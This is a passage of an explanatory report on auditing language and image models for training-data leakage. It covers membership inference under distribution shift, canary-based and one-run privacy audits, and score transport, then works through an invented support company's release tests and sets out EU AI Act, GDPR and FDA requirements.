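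They then searched the training data for members that matched these non-members in number, total length and word frequencies, and in date where they knew it. For some sources, OLMo 2's developers had used only texts above a certain quality score, so the researchers also took members from just above the cut-off and non-members from just below it.

A blind word-counting classifier had an average AUC of 0.50 on the result, and between 0.48 and 0.52 for each of the nine types of text. The best attacks on the models averaged 0.68, so differences in vocabulary probably don't explain their success. The blind check is imperfect because some types of text had fewer than 160 members to learn from, and word counts don't capture every difference in style.

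To test how much the matching mattered, Shi and colleagues kept the non-members but replaced the matched members with random ones of similar length. They did this for seven types of text. Every attack's AUC changed significantly on at least three of them, by as much as 0.42. The direction of the change was unpredictable. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for an attack based on the model's loss, but fell by 0.31 for an attack that compares the loss with how well ordinary compression software shrinks the text.

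### How a shift can hide leakage

An attack's score can fall because the non-members are easier for the model than the members. Suppose training on a text lowers the model's loss on it by 0.2, from 3.0 to 2.8. Members then have a lower loss than similar non-members, which stay at 3.0. But if the non-members are simpler texts with a loss of 2.6, an attack that uses low loss as evidence of membership will rank the non-member as the likelier member in most pairs, and its AUC will be below 0.5.

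Testers therefore can't correct a biased test by subtracting the blind baseline's score from the attack's. In this example, a blind classifier could easily separate the simple texts from the complex ones, but the shift made the attack do worse.

An attacker's reference models can also hide leakage if their training data differs from the assistant's. LiRA and similar attacks use these models to estimate how difficult each record is. If the attacker trains them on last year's conversations, they will have a high loss on any message about the new return policy. The assistant will have a low loss on most such messages, including ones it was not trained on, because it learned the policy from other messages. These low-loss messages will all look like members, and the few that the assistant memorised may no longer stand out.

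*Assessing Membership Inference Attacks under Distribution Shifts* (2024) tested five kinds of mismatch between the target model's training data and the reference models' data, including added noise and a different mix of labels. Some mismatches made attacks less successful, others made them more successful, and the same mismatch could help one attack and hinder another. When an attack fails, the cause may be poor reference models rather than a target model that keeps its training data private.

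### Random inclusion and canaries

The most reliable way to get comparable groups is to assign conversations to them at random before training. Before its monthly retraining, the company could pick 2,000 new conversations, flip a coin for each, and train only on those that came up heads. A conversation on any topic or from any date is then equally likely to end up in either group, so the groups are comparable however far the data has shifted since the last update.

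If one customer's messages resemble each other, the company should flip a single coin to include or exclude all of them. Otherwise, a message it leaves out may have a near-copy in the training data, which would make the excluded message look like a member and hide some of the leakage.

Auditors can also create test records, called canaries, and flip a coin to decide whether to add each one to the training data. A canary might be a message containing a random code or a photograph with the wrong label. Auditors can make canaries unusual enough to leave a clear trace, and no real customer's data is at risk. Because these canaries are chosen to be easy to detect, the result may overstate the risk to a typical customer.

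In the traditional design, engineers train a model many times, with a coin deciding each time whether to include one canary. Each run produces only one guess, so an audit takes hundreds or thousands of runs. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to use many canaries in a single run instead:

1. The auditor prepares the canaries and flips a separate coin for each.
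2. Engineers train the model once, on the normal data plus the canaries that came up heads.
3. The auditor gives every canary a score, such as how far the model's loss on it fell during training.
4. The auditor guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and makes no guess about those in the middle.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses.

*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a later variant in which the auditor prepares several sets of canaries. Engineers train the model on one canary from each set, and the auditor guesses which one they used.

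### From correct guesses to a lower bound on ε

If an auditor guesses right more often than differential privacy allows at the claimed ε, the true ε must be higher. An audit therefore gives a lower limit on ε, while a mathematical proof gives an upper limit.

The difficulty is that a one-run audit changes many records at once, and the general limit for a group of records is very weak. Steinke and colleagues prove that the auditor doesn't need the group limit, because a separate coin decides each canary. With *r* guesses, the chance of getting at least *v* right is no higher than it would be for *r* independent guesses that are each right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the limit for a single guess when δ is 0:

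P(at least v correct) ≤ P(Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v)

A positive δ adds a small term to the right-hand side. The auditor finds the largest ε for which the right-hand side is at most 5%, and can then say with 95% confidence that the true ε is at least that high. The table shows some results for δ = 0.

| Correct guesses | Accuracy the auditor can be confident of | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
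| 55 of 100 | No better than chance | 0 |
| 80 of 100 | 72% | 0.96 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 78% | 1.25 |
| 100 of 100 | 97% | 3.49 |

The second and third rows have the same share of correct guesses, but luck is less likely to produce that share when there are more guesses. With only 100 guesses, even a perfect score can't show that ε is above 3.5.

Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier proven to satisfy ε ≤ 4. They showed that ε was at least 1.8 when the auditor could see the model's parameters after every training step. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

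The gap between 1.8 and 4 doesn't necessarily mean the model is more private than the proof guarantees. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the one-run method can't always reach the true value, even for something as simple as adding bell-curve noise to a number. The canaries can also interfere with each other. If two canaries are similar, training on one changes the model's loss on the other, which makes it harder to tell whether the other canary was included.

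Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Detectability without Interference* by designing canaries that strongly affect their own scores but barely affect each other's. On small image models, these canaries revealed more leakage than those from earlier design methods and took up to 100 times less computation to create.

### Choosing when a canary enters

When a company releases a series of versions, an auditor can also choose which update to add the canary to. Michel and colleagues designed an audit around this choice in February 2026. In each round, the auditor flips a coin and, if it comes up heads, adds the canary to the chosen update. The auditor then compares the versions just before and after that update to guess whether the canary was added.

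After many rounds, the auditor knows the false-positive rate α and the share of added canaries that the test missed, β. These give a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln max[(1 − δ − α)/β, (1 − δ − β)/α]

If α is 5%, β is 60% and δ is negligible, the two ratios are 1.58 and 8, so ε is at least ln 8, or about 2.1. Auditors use cautious upper estimates of α and β instead of the measured rates to allow for chance error.

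Michel and colleagues tested this on a simple classifier of clothing pictures with a proven limit of ε = 8. Comparing the parameters of the two versions gave higher lower bounds than comparing their losses on the canary, and was the only method whose bound stayed above zero as the number of versions grew. Timing also mattered a lot. For this method, later updates gave higher bounds because ordinary records move the parameters less once the model has settled, which makes the canary's effect clearer. A poorly timed canary could therefore make a model look safer than it is, and no general rule yet exists for choosing the best time.

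Michel and colleagues prove that, for running averages, data shifts in other updates don't weaken the test, provided the auditor knows the distribution of the data in the chosen update. The main drawback is the number of rounds required, since each of their audits took 1,900. They suggest combining the method with one-run audits by giving each canary its own update.

### Auditing a model without retraining it

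An outside auditor usually can't add canaries to a commercial model's training data or retrain the model. The auditor may still know some members, such as old Wikipedia pages, and some non-members, such as pages written after training ended. If the developer kept a random test set, it provides non-members comparable to the members. Otherwise, the auditor has to correct for the shift between the older and newer pages.

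Cebere and colleagues do this with a propensity score, the probability that a record is a member given only its content. Suppose 80% of the audit records that resemble a certain page are members. Before the auditor looks at the model, a guess that the page is a member has 4 to 1 odds of being correct. If the model satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, its outputs can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. The auditor counts only success beyond the original 4 to 1 as evidence of leakage.

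The simplest correction treats every record as if it had the most lopsided odds. If propensities range from 20% to 80%, it subtracts ln 4, or 1.39, from the lower bound on ε, even if most propensities are close to 50%. A more precise version randomly discards some guesses, at a rate that depends on each record's propensity. It keeps every guess about records with a propensity of 50%, a quarter of the guesses about records at 80%, and about 1% of the guesses about records at 99%.

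Cebere and colleagues ran a test in which they knew the true privacy level. As the shift grew, an uncorrected audit eventually reported more leakage than was possible, but the corrected audits didn't. The correction is safe if the auditor overestimates the shift, but it can fail if the auditor underestimates it. Because nobody can prove that the estimated propensities are right, Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing them so that critics can look for differences between the groups that the auditor missed.

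The method also needs overlap, meaning that some members and non-members must look alike. If a book's text always reveals whether it dates from before 2020 or after 2023, the text alone is enough to tell members from non-members, and the model's output can't add any information. Cebere and colleagues prove that auditing is impossible without overlap.

### Score transport

In *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing without Retraining* (October 2026), Yang, Pradhan and colleagues instead estimate the scores that the members would have had if the model hadn't trained on them.

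Suppose the members are mostly mathematics papers and the non-members are mostly biology papers. The few mathematics papers among the non-members show how the model scores mathematics it hasn't trained on. The method applies this idea to all the records:

1. An embedding model, separate from the one under audit, converts every record into a vector.
2. The auditor uses the non-members to learn how membership scores depend on the vectors.
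3. The auditor applies this relationship to the members' vectors to estimate what similar non-members would score.
4. The auditor compares the members' actual scores with these estimates and calculates a lower bound on leakage.
5. The auditor estimates how far the bound might be too high, and subtracts that amount.

In the last step, the auditor sorts the non-members by how far they lie in the direction of the members. The auditor then learns the relationship from the non-members furthest from the members and uses it to predict the scores of the nearest ones. Because the real scores of these nearest non-members are known, the auditor can measure how much the prediction error would inflate the bound. Repeating this over different distances shows how the error grows with distance. If the original bound is 0.9 and the likely error at the members' distance is up to 0.3, the auditor subtracts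 0.3 and reports 0.6.

Score transport depends on two assumptions. The first is conditional invariance, which means that non-members with the same vector have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they come from. This would fail if a 2023 paper and a 2026 paper on one topic had the same vector, but the newer one used terms absent from the model's training data. The second is overlap, which would fail if the non-members included no mathematics papers, because the auditor would have to guess how the model would score such papers.

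Yang and colleagues found signs that conditional invariance often fails. On several datasets, true non-members from the members' distribution looked more like members than the method predicted, so the bound before the last step would have been too high. The last step is meant to correct this, but it adds another assumption, that the real error is no worse than the errors among the non-members at the same distance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and hard to check.

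Yang and colleagues measured leakage with μ from Gaussian differential privacy, where 1 is borderline. For an image classifier, an audit with comparable non-members gave a lower bound on μ of 0.76. Using heavily brightened photographs as non-members raised the bound to 1.51, and score transport reduced it to 0.42. With non-members from a different photograph collection, score transport reduced the bound from 2.00 to 0.59. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on scientific papers from February 2023 and used papers from February 2026 as non-members. Two versions of score transport gave bounds of 1.37 and 1.39, close to the 1.49 from comparable non-members.

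The propensity corrections often gave bounds near zero in these tests, especially when the shift was large. Score transport detected more of the leakage, but its guarantee depends on assumptions that are harder to defend. Yang and colleagues also suggest reporting the higher of the two versions' bounds. The reported bound is then too high if either version's bound is, so an auditor who does this should use a stricter confidence level for each version.

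### Can membership inference prove that a model was trained on a text?

Both corrections start with records that the auditor already knows are members, but in a copyright dispute the parties may disagree about membership itself. If a model has a very low loss on one of a publisher's articles, the publisher might present this as proof that the developer trained on the article.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this evidence is unsound. To make a convincing case, the publisher has to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for models trained without the article. That requires the null distribution, the range of results the test would give for such models. Estimating it would mean retraining the model many times on the rest of the training data, which nobody outside the company knows. Even for someone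 who had that data, retraining a large model many times would be far too expensive.

One reply is to measure false positives on articles published after training ended. But these articles differ from the disputed one in date and topic. The test also measures how often one model gives a low loss to other articles, whereas the publisher needs to know how often models trained without the disputed article would give it a low loss by chance.

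Other researchers propose comparing texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date. This reduces the shift, but the test then covers only texts from that short period. Published cutoff dates can also be wrong, and the developer may have collected a particular source much earlier, in which case none of its texts from just before the cutoff are members.

A third proposal compares the published article with unpublished drafts. The final version is probably better written, which could lower its loss. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and news stories, but not on the books, would still have a lower loss on the version with Harry Potter, because many other pages mention him.

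Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The first is a random canary. A publisher could choose one of 1,000 random codes, hide it in an article's web page, and later rank all 1,000 by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the code, the publisher's choice had no effect on the model, so the chosen code is equally likely to have any rank. In general, the chance that the chosen code is among the *k* lowest losses out of *N* is:

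false-positive rate ≤ k/N

If the code is in the lowest ten, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. This limit holds only if the publisher chose the code at random and nobody copied it into other pages that the developer might have used.

The second is a watermark, which works like a canary spread through the text. A random key divides words into two lists, and the publisher slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text tends to favour the same words. The third is extraction, in which a short prompt makes a model output several sentences of distinctive text word for word. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, but it may not show where the developer got the text, since other sites may have copied it.

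Canaries and watermarks can't help with text that a publisher has already released without them, and extraction works only for text that the model has memorised. For many older texts, outsiders may be unable to prove that a model was trained on them unless they can see the developer's records. A company testing its own model doesn't have this problem, because it knows what it trained on and can choose members and non-members at random.

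### What a negative result means

A lower bound of zero on ε means that the audit didn't find leakage, but it doesn't show that ε is zero. Suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses about randomly included canaries and gets 50 right. This is good evidence against a strong leak of the kind tested. If the guesses are roughly independent, the attack's true accuracy on similar canaries is unlikely to exceed about 59%.

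Such a test could easily miss a weak leak. At the 5% level, the auditor needs at least 59 correct guesses out of 100 to show that an attack beats chance. An attack with a true accuracy of 60% would score below 59 about 38% of the time.

The result also covers only the attack, records and access that the auditor used. Another attack might succeed, especially one that uses the parameters or an earlier version of the model. Canaries may be easier or harder to detect than a particular customer's messages, and an average over many records can hide a few that are badly exposed. If the members and non-members weren't comparable, the result may be very weak evidence of whether the model leaks, because a shift between the two groups can lower an attack's score as well as raise it.

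A positive control makes a negative result more informative. The auditor can train a second model that should leak, for example by repeating each included canary 50 times in its training data, and run the same test on it. If the test finds no leakage in that model either, then finding none in the real model is not evidence of privacy.

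## Testing a data change before release, and what regulators require

Companies often change several kinds of source data in one release, so a problem can have more than one possible cause. The case below, including its numbers, is invented and shows one way to organise the tests.

The support company now sells a new supplier's headphones and has received 12,000 of the supplier's old support tickets. Forty of the company's own customers have asked it to delete their records. Engineers have rebuilt the document store, adding the supplier's manuals and cutting all documents into shorter chunks. The company wants to release all three changes in the next monthly update.

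### Recording and separating the changes

Engineers first compare the live system with the planned one, listing every difference in the base model, the source and date of each training record, the documents in each store, the chunk length, the search settings and the prompt. They find that the rebuild also installed a newer embedding model, which nobody had planned. They restore the old one and postpone the upgrade to a later month.

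They then test the changes in steps. The deletions have to come before the supplier's tickets, because testing the tickets alone would mean training again on the 40 customers' conversations.

1. Engineers connect the live model to the new document store, which requires no training.
2. They retrain the model without the 40 customers' records and keep the old store.
3. They add the supplier's tickets, retrain, and still keep the old store.
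4. They connect the model from step 3 to the new store. This is the version the company wants to release.

In steps 2 and 3, the company trains five models with different random seeds. As the no-change control, it uses five models it kept from last month's training, including the live one.

Before step 3, engineers pick 2,000 of the supplier's customers and exclude the tickets of a random half from the training data. This gives the privacy test comparable members and non-members.

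### Setting the limits before seeing the results

The company chooses 1,600 test questions whose right answers should stay the same and 400 about the supplier's products. It also holds back a second set of each kind. The churn test should exclude questions whose answers ought to change, because a different answer to those questions is a success.

Ning and Li recommend a similar procedure for their Snapshot Compatibility Audit, although they didn't test it on real releases. Testers choose the questions without looking at the answers, and they alternate between the old and new versions in case the service itself changes during the test. They also keep every valid reply, including "I don't know", because asking again only when a reply looks bad would make the measured chance variation meaningless.

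There is no general limit on churn. Ning and Li advise setting one for each application, because excess churn isn't always harmful. This company sets its limit at 3 percentage points, about as many changed answers as its staff can check.

The company requires the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy to rule out a fall of more than 2 points. Requiring only that the test find no significant fall would be too lenient, because a data change would almost always pass a test with 50 questions.

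### The results

The company first checks that its privacy test works. A blind baseline separates included customers from excluded ones no better than chance (AUC 0.50), and the attack easily identifies the training records of a model that engineers deliberately trained to leak. The table shows the results for the version with only the deletions (step 2) and the version with all three changes (step 4).

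| Test | Limit set in advance | Deletions only | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 1,600 established questions (live system: 90.0%) | No fall of more than 2 points | 89.9%, pass | 90.4%, pass |
| Accuracy on 400 questions about new products | At least 80% | Not applicable | 84%, pass |
| Excess churn on established questions | At most 3 points | 0.2, pass | 5.0, **fail** |
| Deleted customers' email addresses extracted | None | 0, pass | 0, pass |
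| Remaining customers' addresses extracted, average of five models (last month's models: 2) | At most 4 | 2, pass | 9, **fail** |
| Supplier's customers identified at a 1% false-positive rate | At most 2% | Not applicable | 6%, **fail** |

Accuracy on the established questions rose slightly because 67 answers went from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong. The confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.0 point to a rise of 1.8 points, so the version passes.

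Answers differed 12% of the time between old and new models and 7% of the time between models of the same version, an excess of 5 points. Most of this came from the document store, since connecting the live model to the new store produced an excess of 4.1 points on its own. When staff read the 61 lost answers, they found that 38 gave the supplier's former return period of 14 days instead of the company's 30, a problem that measuring only accuracy would have missed. Chunks in the old store were long enough to include the heading showing whose policy it was, but the new store's shorter chunks separated that heading from the policy text.

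The leak has a different cause. Last month's five models each revealed 1 to 3 of the remaining customers' addresses, while the five new ones each revealed 7 to 11. If the change in data had no effect, all five new models would reveal more than all five old ones only 1 time in 252. The models with only the deletions revealed no more than last month's, so the supplier's tickets are the likely cause. They contain thousands of addresses that share names and domains with existing customers' addresses. Many of the tickets are email threads in which each reply quotes all the earlier messages, so the model was trained on some customers' words ten times.

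### Release, repair or roll back?

The company has reasons not to accept the churn, even though some of the changed answers are improvements and engineers can correct a wrong return period within a day. It set its limit in advance so that nobody could dismiss it afterwards, and the fault is easy to fix.

The leak is a stronger reason to wait, because the company can't take back an address once someone has extracted it. A filter that blocks email addresses in replies would hide most of the extraction problem, but the addresses would stay in the model's parameters. The filter also wouldn't stop an attacker from identifying the supplier's customers.

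Keeping the live system isn't a good option either. Its model was trained on the 40 customers' conversations, so their deletion requests would remain unfulfilled. Releasing the new version and later rolling back to the old one would create the same problem.

The company therefore releases the version with only the deletions, which passed every applicable test. It adds the filter because that version still reveals about two addresses. Engineers then repair the other two changes by copying each document's heading into all its chunks, stripping the quoted messages from the tickets, and replacing email addresses in all the training records with a placeholder.

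They test the repaired version on the questions they had held back, because they designed the repairs around the failures in the first set. Excess churn is 1.6 points, the models reveal no addresses, and the attack identifies 1.4% of the supplier's customers. Accuracy passes again, so the company releases the update. It destroys the older models but keeps the deletions-only version in case it needs to roll back.

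### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its rules on accuracy and robustness cover only systems it classes as high-risk. These include those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary shop's support assistant probably isn't high-risk.

Those rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. One stated reason is that the technical standards for meeting the requirements are late.

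Once the rules apply, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's level of accuracy and how they measured it. If a system keeps learning after release, providers must reduce the risk that its biased outputs become its future inputs. They must also protect against attacks on confidentiality where appropriate.

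Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require any particular test. Instead, the Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. It is also unclear whether the requirement to perform "consistently" covers churn. The word refers to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a system whose accuracy stays at 90% while many of its answers change might well comply.

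Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after sale. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page requires them to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and to write a monitoring plan. It doesn't specify which measures to use or how large a drop requires action. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan. The Omnibus didn't formally postpone Article 72, but it did postpone the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check compliance with, so the duty probably has little practical effect until they apply.

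If a high-risk system is on the market before the new dates, the Act's high-risk rules will generally apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. It is unclear from the amended provision whether retraining on new data counts as such a change, so retraining an older system might bring it under those rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

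### When a model counts as anonymous

Data protection law already applies to the support assistant. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds anyone who processes personal data, but it doesn't cover anonymous information. A company might therefore argue that the GDPR doesn't cover its model because the model is anonymous, even though the company trained it on customers' conversations.

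Under *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if someone is very unlikely to extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The likelihood of each must be "insignificant" for every person, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

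The opinion is advice on how to apply the law. *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models*, a post by the AI governance software vendor Enzai, says the opinion doesn't bind companies but that authorities will probably follow it.

The EDPB doesn't set a numerical threshold for "insignificant". It gives examples of attacks to test against, including membership inference, regurgitation of training data and reconstruction, but doesn't prescribe a procedure or a pass mark. It also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. Authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

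By this standard, the invented company couldn't call its live model anonymous. Its limit of four extracted addresses was useful for comparing versions, but a model that reveals two on average still exposes real people. The filter wouldn't be enough to change that, because the EDPB notes that measures applied to outputs may not prevent someone with direct access to the model from extracting data. The repaired version has a better case for being called anonymous, but revealing no addresses in one set of tests is weak evidence on its own, especially as names and order details remain in the training data.

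The advice on documentation has the most legal force, because the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply. The EDPB says authorities should ideally check who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, along with the results. If an authority can't confirm from the records that the measures were effective, it can conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

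The opinion lists the frequency of testing among the factors authorities should consider. It doesn't say that every update requires a new test, even though adding or deleting some records can expose others.

### Planned changes to AI medical devices

US law deals with updates more directly, at least for medical devices. A manufacturer must generally get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily have such an effect, so the law lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

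The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) advises manufacturers on what to put in the plan. The National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current version to 18 August 2025. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can take another approach that satisfies the law.

The FDA recommends that a plan describe each change, the risks, and how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain and test the device. The manufacturer should assess the effect of each change separately and of all the changes together. The test data should be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. The FDA asks manufacturers that plan to reuse a test set how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. The support company avoided this problem by locking away a second test set.

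The manufacturer should compare an updated device with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a plan allows accuracy to fall by at most 1 point per update, and five updates in a row each lose 1 point. All five pass a comparison with the previous version, but a comparison with the original would show that the device is now 5 points less accurate than the one the FDA reviewed.

Under the guidance, the manufacturer proposes its own measures, tests and acceptance criteria, and the FDA reviews them before any update takes place. The guidance sets no general accuracy threshold and requires no particular statistical test. The FDA does ask how the manufacturer will check that improving one measure, such as sensitivity, doesn't unacceptably worsen another, such as specificity. A manufacturer could still meet its criteria without counting how many individual answers changed.

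The plan should say that if an update fails a test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer will record it and not release the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. According to a summary of the August version by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a plan should also include monitoring in real use and criteria for rolling back.

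The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal consequences. A manufacturer that releases an update after missing its own criteria has departed from the plan. The FDA says this would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines.
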